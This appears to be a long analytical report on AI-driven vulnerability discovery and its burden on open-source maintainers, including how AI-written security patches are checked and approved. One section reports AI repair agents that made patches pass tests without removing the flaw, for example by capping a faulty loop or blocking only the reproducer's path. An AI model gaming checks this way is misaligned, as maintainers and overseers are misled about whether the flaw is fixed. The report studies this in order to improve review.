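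Anthropic's confirmation rate rose from 91.4% in August to 94.2% in November, but this is not good evidence that the findings improved. Over those ten weeks, the number of confirmed findings rose by 1,433, while the number reviewed rose by only 1,368. New reviews alone can't account for that many confirmations, so Anthropic or the firms must have revised some earlier verdicts or removed some findings from the count. The review totals above are therefore also approximate.

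### VulnCheck's criticism

Garrity returned to the subject on November 9 in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He accepts that AI is a valuable tool for finding vulnerabilities but argues that Anthropic's results don't match its claims. Of 37,966 findings, the ledger listed 217 as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Since the previous update, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Garrity had also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. When Poireault (2026) covered the analysis two days later in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic had not answered a request for comment.

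VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and, as Cornelißen points out, ends the article with an advertisement for its products. That gives it a reason to make a rival source of findings look bad. Its numbers match the ledger, but there are problems with how VulnCheck interprets some of them.

#### 217 fixes or 629?

The ledger has 217 entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's count of 629 covers all reported findings for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report, and Cornelißen found that it includes the 217. The other 412 have patches but aren't yet marked "fixed" in the ledger, most likely because Anthropic fills in an entry only when the disclosure period ends, which can be weeks after the patch.

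The choice of figure affects the trend most. The dashboard's total in late August was 421 patches, so maintainers had released about 208 more by November, not 15. Garrity had noticed the mismatch between dashboard and ledger in September and wondered whether anyone was reviewing the ledger properly, but his November article used the lower number without mentioning the higher one. Comparing either figure with 37,966 is also unfair to maintainers, who can't patch findings they haven't received. They had patched 12% of those they had.

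That share is still low. In May, when it was 6%, Anthropic gave three reasons. Most reports were still well inside the 90-day period. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for the patches and probably misses a few. The reports also added to the workload of people who already had too much to do.

By late August the first reason no longer applied to the 1,596 reports sent before May 22, because their 90 days had passed. Even if all 421 patches known by then were for those reports, maintainers had patched only about a quarter of them. Some of the reports were probably wrong or repeated, and some patches went uncounted, but overload seems to explain much of the rest. Companies fixing their own code, such as Mozilla with Firefox, have moved much faster.

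#### Duplicates and exploited flaws

VulnCheck treats the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own findings. A finding that repeats an issue somebody else had already reported is recorded as withdrawn. The jump in duplicates from two to more than 1,600 is also partly a change in record-keeping, because the August ledger used the label "merged" instead.

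Maintainers still had to deal with duplicate reports. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. The November dashboard lists only 3,225 direct reports because Anthropic stopped counting the many duplicates it had found and some reports it had withdrawn. If those corrections explain the whole difference, maintainers did not need about a third of the unreviewed reports.

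The small number of exploited flaws is VulnCheck's weakest point. Two in 442 is about 0.5%, and Mosk's figure for published vulnerabilities in general is only about 1% within two or three months. The low count also can't show whether the programme succeeded in getting flaws fixed before attackers used them, as intended, or failed by finding flaws that were never worth exploiting.

The 442 CVEs leave out most of what Glasswing's partners found in their own products. In *Disclosed CVEs*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson (2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Other AI tools were improving at the same time, so Glasswing may not account for the whole increase, but the programme's effect is probably larger than VulnCheck's 0.5%.

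VulnCheck is on firmer ground when it says that the work of triage is moving to open-source maintainers. Its main evidence is OSS Scanner.

### OSS Scanner

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on October 8, 2026, explaining that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. The scanner is modeled on OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them malformed input. A core maintainer applies through a pull request, supplying a contact address and a file of instructions for building the program. Anthropic checks by hand that the applicant is a core maintainer. It accepts established projects that matter for infrastructure or users' security, deciding case by case. Two days after the launch, nine projects had joined.

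Claude then scans the code on a machine without internet access, and other AI agents check the findings. The maintainers receive a bundle of reports by email. Each report includes an explanation, a reproducer and, where possible, a suggested patch and the change that introduced the flaw. Later scans look for new flaws and ones that earlier scans missed. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, which could prevent some of the disagreements described above. They can also pause the reports or leave.

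Unreviewed findings have no disclosure deadline. If a reviewer later validates one through Anthropic's usual process, a disclosure period may start when the maintainers hear of it.

Anthropic had penetration testers, who break into systems with permission, assess an early version. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the results for 97 findings from 48 projects. The testers judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for a normal report, 11 were real but repeated a known issue or another finding, and one was wrong. By the definition behind the 94.2% rate, 96 of the 97 would count as true positives.

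Anthropic pays the testers, who also check its other findings. Cornelißen notes a more important limit. The test covered only findings rated high or critical, and none of the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported to curl was rated that high. The test supports the claim that OSS Scanner's most serious findings are usually real, but it doesn't show how a maintainer would fare with a long list of minor ones.

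On its *OSS Scanner* page, Anthropic says the service suits projects that can already keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws, but acknowledges that many projects have more reports than they can handle.

### Who does the checking now?

Cornelißen argues that OSS Scanner shifts the checking to the same people who have to write the fix. This is largely right, though some of the work disappears. Maintainers recheck the firms' reports anyway, so when a finding is genuine, skipping the firm saves the firm's time and perhaps months of waiting. The maintainer's check can be short if the report includes a good reproducer. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Anthropic that a report with a working exploit is "basically job done" for an engineer, who can verify it immediately.

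The maintainer's extra work depends on what the firm would have removed. In the test, a firm would have forwarded 85 of the 97 findings, so a maintainer without a firm would read about 14% more reports. If a third of the bulk reports sent before October were unnecessary, maintainers who took them read about 50% more reports than they needed to. The firms also correct inflated severity ratings, which the maintainer would otherwise have to do.

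The firms' slowness also unintentionally limits how many reports reach any one project. They reviewed roughly 400 findings in October for the whole open-source programme, and a few days later curl received 45 in a single email. Getting reports faster helps a team with time to spare, which can fix flaws that would otherwise have sat in Anthropic's queue. But if a team is near its limit, the same email lengthens the wait for every other report, including those about more serious flaws. Anthropic's advice about who should join follows from this and is sensible.

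It also means the service helps the projects that need it least. Cornelißen gives the example of a library that two people maintain in their evenings and that many other programs depend on. Such a project has to wait until one of the firms has time to review its findings. Sending it dozens of unreviewed reports would probably be worse, so the remedy would have to be more reviewers. Anthropic supports a project that helps maintainers with triage.

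The terms of the service leave the risk with the maintainers who join. They are responsible for checking every report and patch and must keep the reports confidential until they have fixed the flaw. If something goes wrong, they can recover at most $1,000 from Anthropic. They have no deadline, which spares them pressure but also means that a serious vulnerability could sit unread among minor ones without anyone asking about it or the software's users knowing.

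Cornelißen runs KIberschutz, a much smaller AI-assisted search for flaws that verifies each finding and attaches a reproducible proof before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% for Anthropic's reports. Fifteen projects are too few for a fair comparison, and Cornelißen has an interest in the result. He also acknowledges that checking every finding takes time and limits how many he can send.

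## Reducing maintainers' review load: better reports, filtering and paid help

Cornelißen's results suggest that maintainers act on findings that somebody has already checked. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Hong Kong, used far more data to study what makes a report useful. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, they followed 120,918 bug reports in 101 open-source projects from January 2024 to September 2026, recording how reporters had used AI and how maintainers responded.

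### Which uses of AI go with valid reports

Liu and colleagues drew 100 projects at random from 376 popular ones on GitHub and added the Linux kernel. They studied public reports, so their data don't include reports sent to private security inboxes like curl's.

Reports with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7% of the total in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. In most of them, a person had run into a bug while using the software and then asked an AI tool for help with it. Reports of bugs that AI discovered are newer, with 23 in 2025 and 372 in the first nine months of 2026. The total number of reports stayed fairly stable, so the surge at curl and on the kernel's security list has not reached every bug tracker.

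The team counted a report as valid if maintainers confirmed a real bug. Among AI-involved reports that received a verdict, the confirmation rate rose by about 4.9 percentage points a quarter, but these reports were no more likely to be valid than other reports from the same project and quarter. This rise may overstate the improvement, because maintainers left 52% of AI-involved reports undecided in 2026, up from 43% in 2024. Some of the 2026 reports were only weeks old, but others may be weak ones that nobody wanted to spend time on.

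Maintainers gave the least attention to bugs that AI had discovered. They confirmed 26% of those reports, rejected 12% and gave no clear verdict on 62%. Of the 160 that closed within 90 days, 71 closed without a verdict or a follow-up comment. Liu and colleagues suggest that such reports often start from reading code, so no user has been affected by the bug, and that there may be no one to answer questions. A busy project can more safely ignore a report of an ordinary bug than one of a claimed vulnerability.

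The odds that maintainers confirmed a report depended on how the reporter used AI. The table covers AI-assisted reports, in which a person found the bug first. Its last column compares these odds with and without each use of AI, after adjusting for the project, the quarter, how the reporter found the bug and how complete the report was.

| What AI helped with | Share of AI-assisted reports | Odds ratio for a valid report (95% interval) |
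|---|---|---|
| Reproducing or testing the bug | 12.7% | 2.25 (1.16–4.38) |
| Diagnosing the cause | 55.7% | 1.42 (1.07–1.87) |
| Writing the report | 32.9% | 1.05 (0.78–1.41) |

An odds ratio of 2.25 would raise a 50% chance of confirmation to about 69%. Help with the writing made no measurable difference. The figures don't prove that AI caused the improvement, since people who reproduce a bug are probably more careful in other ways too. But the figures do support curl's preference for a short explanation and a working reproducer over hundreds of lines of text.

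A reproducer helps only if it works. Maintainers rejected eight of the 34 explicitly AI-generated reproducers (23.53%), compared with 5.14% of the others. With so few AI-generated cases, their exact rejection rate is very uncertain, but the gap is too large to put down to chance. Reporters who run a reproducer before submitting it will find many of these failures in minutes and spare maintainers the same test.

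Liu and colleagues could not read every discussion, so they used a language model to assign the labels. A second model labelled everything again, and three reviewers settled the disagreements. This can't catch a mistake that both models made. The labels also depend on somebody mentioning AI, so some AI-assisted reports probably ended up in the comparison group.

The team then followed its own advice when reporting 53 bugs that AI had found by fuzzing, the kind of malformed-input testing that OSS-Fuzz does. Each report named the affected version and component and included the smallest input that triggered the failure. A person reran that input on the latest version, a colleague checked that the test used the program correctly, and the sender stayed available for questions. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the bugs, rejected two and had not decided on the rest.

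Liu and colleagues compare that 70% with the 26% for AI-discovered bugs in their data. This comparison overstates the benefit of careful checking, because fuzzing starts from an actual failure, while half of the AI-discovered bugs came from reading source code. Among reports that received a verdict, maintainers confirmed 73% of all fuzzing reports and 95% of the team's own, so careful checking still seems to have helped.

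### Burnout and project rules

Pull requests compete with bug reports for maintainers' time. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers about pull requests. Maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of incoming pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. Maintainers of large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions, and they worried more about burnout than about code quality or anything else.

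These are impressions from a small group, and the category "low-quality or AI-generated" combines bad changes with good ones written with AI. The survey also found that about one in five contributors never mention using AI, which is another reason to think Liu and colleagues undercounted AI use.

Repository records also support the maintainers' account. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared the activity of 294 projects in 2025 with predictions based on the projects' earlier history. Pull requests increased, but maintainers accepted a smaller share of them. For people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18% below the prediction. The method can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed in 2025, so the results don't prove the maintainers' account.

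Many projects have responded with rules. According to the Linux Foundation survey, about a third have a formal policy that allows AI-assisted contributions, and a tenth ban them. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) examined the policies of 67 projects and communities in *To Ban or not to Ban?*. Some prohibit AI-generated work, often because of doubts about who owns the code. Others accept it if contributors disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the result. Still others have no special rules for AI and apply their existing quality standards to all contributions.

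A ban on AI use reduces the load only if people obey it, and curl found that reporters soon stopped admitting they had used AI. It is easier to check whether reporters can take responsibility for a report, because a reviewer can ask them about it. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, said that many reporters now lack the knowledge to answer such questions. A project that closes reports their senders can't explain will save time, though it will occasionally miss a real bug.

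Stricter rules can also reduce future review capacity. Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers, collected 11 possible remedies and asked 229 practitioners about them. Communities tended to choose defensive measures that took little effort, such as closing channels to outsiders. These measures save reviewers' time now but can turn away newcomers who might later become reviewers.

### How GitHub and Microsoft filtered thousands of findings

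Someone other than the maintainer can also do the first check. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a trial in which Microsoft and GitHub suggested fixes to open-source maintainers. A Microsoft model scanned the code of AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, and GitHub Security Lab, GitHub's security research team, removed duplicate findings. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a specific fix before anyone contacted the maintainers.

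The human checking took about two days per project on average. The researchers spent about an hour for each report they sent if that means two days of one person's work, or nearly seven hours if all seven worked both days. In a working year of 250 days, the same team could check between 125 and 875 projects, assuming other projects take about as long. That would greatly help those projects, but they are a small fraction of the open-source software in use.

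Filtering saved maintainers a lot of time. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, before work on a fix could begin. At that rate, the 99 reports would take 50 to 99 hours. Even 2,000 unfiltered findings would take at least 1,000 hours, although maintainers could have closed obvious duplicates faster.

By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. This 56% share is well above the 12% for Anthropic's reports to open-source projects. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of projects, since all six had received support from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund and their maintainers therefore had more security training than most. The reports also included suggested fixes that had been checked. A Netty maintainer said that finding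 vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time, which fits the 44 flaws still unfixed.

According to *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), GitHub Security Lab applies the same rule to its own AI audits, in which a researcher checks every report. The lab's careful reporting had good results before the recent surge. GitHub (2023) calculated that 96% of the lab's reports ended in a fix, compared with 80% of those in its advisory database.

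### Mozilla and the Linux kernel

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, can check vulnerability reports and fix the flaws itself. Liu and colleagues cite it as an organisation that has used reproducible test cases to confirm and fix AI-discovered vulnerabilities. A good test case saves work because an engineer can run it to confirm the flaw, run it again to check the fix, and leave it in the automated tests to catch the flaw if it returns.

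A volunteer project can use test cases in the same way, but it lacks Mozilla's paid staff. When a scan produces a large batch of findings, Mozilla can reassign engineers who already know the code and control the release. A volunteer with another job may have only a few evenings a week, and nobody can assign more people to help. Stucke's 59-day estimate for Mozilla implies that some critical items had waited a long time even with paid staff.

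The Linux kernel has many more developers than most projects, yet its security team has also struggled. Its maintainers describe the same change in report quality that Stenberg describes at curl. By March 2026, according to Liu and colleagues, the senior kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman had observed that poor AI submissions had given way to "real reports". In Poireault (2026), *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Robinson dates the wider shift to that spring, when AI companies began giving selected defenders access to stronger models. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Poireault that the security reports and enquiries it received had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70.

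Checked reports have done well at the kernel too. FORGE Lab used MDASH on the kernel and sent 59 bug reports, which led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). The researchers also built eight working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. The CVE share, 56%, is far above the 11% for curl's OSS Scanner findings, but the two are hard to compare. The kernel's CVE team issues CVEs for almost any fix that might affect security, whereas curl tries to avoid issuing them for trivial flaws.

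Better reports did not solve the kernel's problem with duplicates, so its developers sent duplicate AI-generated reports away from the private security list, as Afroz and colleagues describe. A maintainer has to answer each copy sent to a private list because reporters can't see what others have already sent, whereas in public reporters can check first. The developers also require a person to sign off on every AI-assisted contribution and ask for an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool.

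### What the money pays for

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. It pays in credits for the company's models, not wages, according to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Grants will support patching vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways other projects can copy, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. TNW points out that credits help projects that already have people to use them.

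If the $35 million Anthropic offered in credits had been cash, it would have paid for about 250 engineers for a year at the $72 an hour that Contrast Security assumed. Anthropic might not have offered that much in cash, since credits probably cost it less than their face value. The effect on review also depends on how projects use the credits. More scanning would add findings to the review queue, while redesigning software to remove a whole class of flaws would permanently reduce the number of new findings.

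GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund pays maintainers to take part in a three-week security programme (*Securing the supply chain at scale*, 2025). In *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, GitHub adds $5.5 million in cloud credits and funding for training and expertise, and promises features to reduce low-quality reports. It also offers free tools, including code scanning, to more than 280,000 eligible maintainers, according to SecurityBrief US. The training should make existing reviewers more capable, but it doesn't add reviewers to a project.

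Alpha-Omega, a grant programme under the Linux Foundation, comes closer to doing that. It has paid for security posts at organisations such as the Python Software Foundation. Someone in such a post can triage reports during working hours, and do it for long enough to learn the code. Of the forms of support described here, this one most directly adds qualified reviewers, though only at the organisations that receive a grant.

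Industry has also formed coalitions. Poireault lists five that companies and foundations announced between May and July 2026:

- **Lightwell**, from IBM and Red Hat, has $5 billion behind it and concentrates on the open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers run.
- **Athena** comes from the software security company Chainguard.
- **Akrites** is a Linux Foundation project.
- **The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance** comes from the Linux Foundation's forum for the financial sector.
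- **The Open Secure AI Alliance** is led by the chipmaker NVIDIA.

All five aim to speed up repairs, partly with AI. The original projects' maintainers have less to do if the companies' engineers confirm findings, write fixes and send them back to the project. Repairs made only to customers' copies still leave the maintainers to handle the flaw themselves. Demand for such help comes from banks as well as volunteers. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, said that banks had contacted the company after using AI to find vulnerabilities they were not equipped to fix.

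The US government's Gold Eagle programme, launched in July, is meant to become a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. It could spare maintainers many duplicate reports if it compares submissions before passing them on, but it would need staff.

Regular income is very uneven across open-source organizations. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Linux Foundation received $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, received $2.4 million. Most users of open-source software pay nothing, so even a popular volunteer project can't count on having the money to pay a reviewer.

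### Fewer reports, faster reviews or more reviewers

The measures can relieve a review team in three ways, each with its own cost.

| Effect on the team | Measures | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer items arrive | Limits on submissions; no bounties; removal of duplicates and false findings before sending; safer designs | Limits can exclude good reports and future maintainers; filtering needs skilled people elsewhere |
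| Each item takes less time | Tested reproducers; short reports that name the affected component; checked repair suggestions | Untested AI output takes extra time to disprove |
| More people review | Paid security posts; help from companies' engineers; public handling of minor flaws | Posts need lasting funds; newcomers need time to learn the code |

The team in the earlier example can review 10 reports a day and receives 9.5, and its mean time to a decision is two days. Receiving a tenth fewer reports would reduce that to about 0.7 days, spending a tenth less time on each report would reduce it to 0.6, and adding a tenth more reviewers would reduce it to 0.7. These results are close enough that a project can reasonably start with whichever measure is easiest to put in place. For volunteers, that is usually limiting incoming reports, because they can write a rule in an afternoon but may need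 years to train a reviewer.

AI can help with all of this without acting autonomously. In MDASH, a model produced the findings and people decided which ones to send. Three-quarters of the maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI to help vet submissions, usually to summarise a change or look for logic errors. Liu and colleagues found visible AI involvement in 3.4% of maintainers' replies in 2026, up from 0.07% in 2024, but a reply doesn't show whether the maintainer read an AI summary before writing it. In most of the visible cases, the AI examined code, tested a reported bug or suggested a fix, none of which requires permission to change the project.

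## AI-written patches and who approves them

When a report comes with a suggested fix, the maintainer has less code to write but more to check. Whether that saves time depends on how often the fix is right and how long it takes to check. Some AI systems now produce fixes from start to finish, and a few can also approve them.

### How an automated repair system works

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared seven repair systems and found that all of them follow roughly the same sequence. For the image viewer described earlier, which writes past the end of its memory when a file gives a false width, the sequence would go like this:

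1. The system runs the reproducer on a copy of the viewer with a sanitizer attached. A sanitizer is a tool that stops a program at an invalid memory access and prints where it happened.
2. The system locates the fault. The viewer crashes where it writes the pixels, but the mistake may be much earlier, where it read the width and failed to check it. A language model searches the code that connects the two places.
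3. The model drafts a change, such as rejecting any file whose stated width doesn't match its data.
4. The system rebuilds the viewer, then runs the reproducer and the project's own tests. If anything fails, it discards the draft and gives the error message to the model for another attempt.
5. The system removes patches that repeat each other and presents the rest.

Some systems add checks to the fourth step. They try other inputs that trigger the same flaw, fuzz the patched program for a few minutes, or ask a language model whether the patch fixes the cause of the flaw.

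### The AI Cyber Challenge

The seven systems were the finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. In the final, held in August 2025, the systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits.

The organisers planted 63 flaws in real C and Java programs, including curl. They wrote most of these by hand, imitating old bugs, so that the models could not reproduce memorised answers. Each scored program came with test code for feeding it inputs, which many real projects lack.

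Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Early news reports of the final gave lower percentages because DARPA had mistakenly counted 70 planted flaws. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11. CyberScoop reported that all 11 were in Java programs and that the systems patched none of the six real flaws in C programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

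The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and DARPA puts the mean cost per task at $152. A successful task could also be a reproducer or a correct verdict on somebody else's report, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists total spending of $359,000 on computing and models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws the teams patched (43 planted and 11 real). One system working alone would probably cost less per flaw, since the seven teams often repaired the same ones.

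Under the scoring rules, a team lost only 6% of its score for a program if half of its submissions for that program were wrong. The system from the security company Theori finished third although only 31.7% of its patches were correct, compared with 83.8% for the winning system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis. Most of the invalid patches from Theori's system came in bursts on one or two programs, but a maintainer would still have had to read them.

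Reliability affected the ranking even more. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final, and nobody could restart them under the rules. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that used only basic techniques but kept running would have placed in the top three.

The teams released their systems as open-source software after the final, and DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for integrating them into software used in critical infrastructure. Adoption has been difficult because the teams built the systems for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per program, while a small project needs something cheap that runs on one machine. A follow-up project, OSS-CRS, is adapting the technology for wider use.

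### What a person still has to judge

A patch that passes the checks stops the known reproducers from working and breaks nothing that the project's tests cover, but someone still has to decide whether it removes the cause of the flaw. Zhang and colleagues describe programs that hung because of an endless loop. AI agents "fixed" them by limiting the number of repetitions, which stopped the hang on the test file but left the faulty loop in place. In other cases, an agent blocked the path that the reproducer used but left other paths to the same flaw open.

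The reviewer also has to check whether the patch changes anything users rely on. One patch for the image library libavif passed the existing tests and stopped a crash, but gave the edges of some pictures the wrong colours. Another, for a Java library that unpacks archives, also passed the existing tests but turned relative links between files into absolute ones, which can break if someone moves the unpacked folder.

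Finally, the maintainers will have to keep working with the patched code. Some patches cleared an invalid pointer where the program called a faulty memory function, without fixing the function itself. Anyone who calls that function in future will need to know about the problem and repeat the workaround. Judging a patch like this takes knowledge of the project, and sometimes of its subject. For example, a correct fix for one flaw in the network analyser Wireshark depended on how a protocol for industrial cameras arranges its memory addresses.

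### How often patches pass the tests and are still wrong

To measure this, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler repair agents the 63 planted flaws, each with a working reproducer and the sanitizer's output. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent specialised in security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Two reviewers then independently examined the patches that had passed the build, the reproducer and the tests.

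| Agent | Passed all automatic checks | Rejected by the reviewers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (37.7%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (45.6%) | 31 |

The manual review took two person-weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is about 44 minutes for each of the 110 patches, or 75 minutes for each correct one. Model fees for the two agents totaled $341. At $72 an hour, the rate used earlier, the reviewers' time would cost $5,760, about 17 times as much.

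A project with one reviewer per patch would need roughly half that time. Its maintainers would know the code better than the researchers did, but they would also have to decide whether to maintain the change. Even 37 minutes per correct patch could cancel much of the time saved at a project like curl, where fixes are usually quick to write. AI-written patches should save more time where the fix is long or unfamiliar.

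Newer models very likely make fewer of these mistakes, though how many fewer is unknown. curl's experience with the patches from OSS Scanner suggests that the problem remained in November 2026.

The challenge systems also show that better automatic checks can help. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several reproducers, fuzzed the patched program, or had a model criticise the result. The system from the university team Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and submitted no incorrect patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to its strict filtering and partly to which flaws it happened to patch.

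### Can a second AI model do the checking?

An AI reviewer can read every change, which people often can't. Anthropic runs one on nearly all of its own pull requests. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to rule out false alarms and rank what remains. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. That figure doesn't measure how many of the comments were right or how many bugs the reviewer missed. A person still has to approve each change, as with the review bots at curl.

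The AI Cyber Challenge included a test of AI judgement in which the organisers sent the systems 13 reports of possible flaws, eight of them valid. Two of the systems that relied mainly on a language model's opinion judged 10 and 9 correctly. A system that called every report valid would have got 8 right. The sample is far too small to rank the systems, but it gives little reason to trust a model's opinion without other evidence.

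Adding a second AI reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each reviewer misses a share *q* of the wrong patches, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Then

share of wrong patches that both miss = *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

If each reviewer misses 20 out of 100 wrong patches, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between misses | Wrong patches that both miss, out of 100 |
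|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 16 |
| 1 | 20 |

The second reviewer catches 16 of the 20 wrong patches that the first one missed if the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, but only four if their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The second reviewer's own accuracy is the same in both cases.

The results for the two repair agents suggest how large the correlation can be. At least one agent correctly patched 36 of the 63 flaws. Since Claude Code patched 33 and MultiRetrieval 31, both must have succeeded on 28 and both failed on 27. If their results had been independent, both would have succeeded on about 16 and failed on about 15. The correlation between their results is 0.75.

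This correlation is between two agents' errors in writing patches, and their errors in reviewing patches could be more or less alike. Both agents also used the same model, so the errors of models from different companies might overlap less. Part of the correlation exists because some flaws are hard for any agent, and probably for people too. But that would not make a second reviewer more useful, since it would still tend to fail on the patches that had fooled the first.

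It therefore makes sense to combine a model with checks that fail for different reasons. A fuzzer doesn't interpret the code, so a plausible explanation can't affect its results, and it may find an input that still crashes the program. It would not detect a change in the colour of a picture's edges, which a person or a model might catch by comparing the old and new code.

### CodeMender and Claude Security

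Google DeepMind's CodeMender combines several of these methods. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes an agent that uses a debugger, fuzzing and tools that analyse code mathematically. A separate model compares the original and changed code to check that the program still behaves as it should. In one case, the crash report pointed to a memory overflow, but the agent traced the cause to how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file.

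CodeMender can also rewrite code before anyone has found a flaw in it. DeepMind used it to annotate parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler adds checks that keep memory accesses within bounds. In 2023, attackers used a flaw in this library to break into iPhones without the owner doing anything. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made that flaw impossible to exploit, along with most other overflows in the annotated code. Such rewrites give maintainers more to review now but should mean fewer reports later.

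In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes that open-source projects accepted, some to programs of up to 4.5 million lines of code. DeepMind's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it, and each project's maintainers then decided whether to accept it. The 72 fixes therefore reflect the reviewers' work as well as the agent's, and judging the agent's accuracy would also require knowing how many patches the researchers rejected.

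By late 2026, CodeMender was a Google Cloud product for companies to run on their own code. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* describes separate commands for finding, verifying and fixing flaws. To verify a finding, the agent builds the program and tries to exploit the flaw, which should remove many false reports before anyone reads them. According to SecurityBrief UK, people see a patch only after it has passed the automatic checks. The overview gives no newer count of accepted fixes.

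Anthropic's Claude Security also scans a customer's code and suggests patches. Anthropic said at the launch that Claude first tries to disprove each of its findings. This filters out some false reports, but when a model checks its own work, its errors in the two steps are correlated. The customer's staff see the remaining findings, each with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a proposed fix. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*, customers have to make the fix through Claude Code, and a person has to approve it before deployment. On its product page, *Claude Security*, Anthropic likewise promises that a person will review and approve every patch.

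Customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of its public beta in spring 2026, by Anthropic's own count. By May 22, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The company attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, without having to wait for volunteers or go through coordinated disclosure. Anthropic gave no figure for how many of the 2,100 patches were incomplete or caused new problems.

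In October, Anthropic added continuous scanning to Claude Security. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* that the service now rescans code as it changes, marks a finding as fixed when a patch arrives, and reopens it if the flaw comes back. Customers can also describe which parts of their software outsiders can reach. A security director at the compliance company Vanta said the findings matched Vanta's priorities once it had done this. Smith (2026) reports in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* that since December, Claude Security has also been able to check GitHub pull requests and recommend repairs before the code is merged.

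### Merging without human approval

No company or project is known to merge security fixes without any human approval. Anthropic's development process comes fairly close. Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude produces about 80% of the code the company merges and that an internal AI agent carries out more than half of all merges. Clinton says human engineers still own the final approval.

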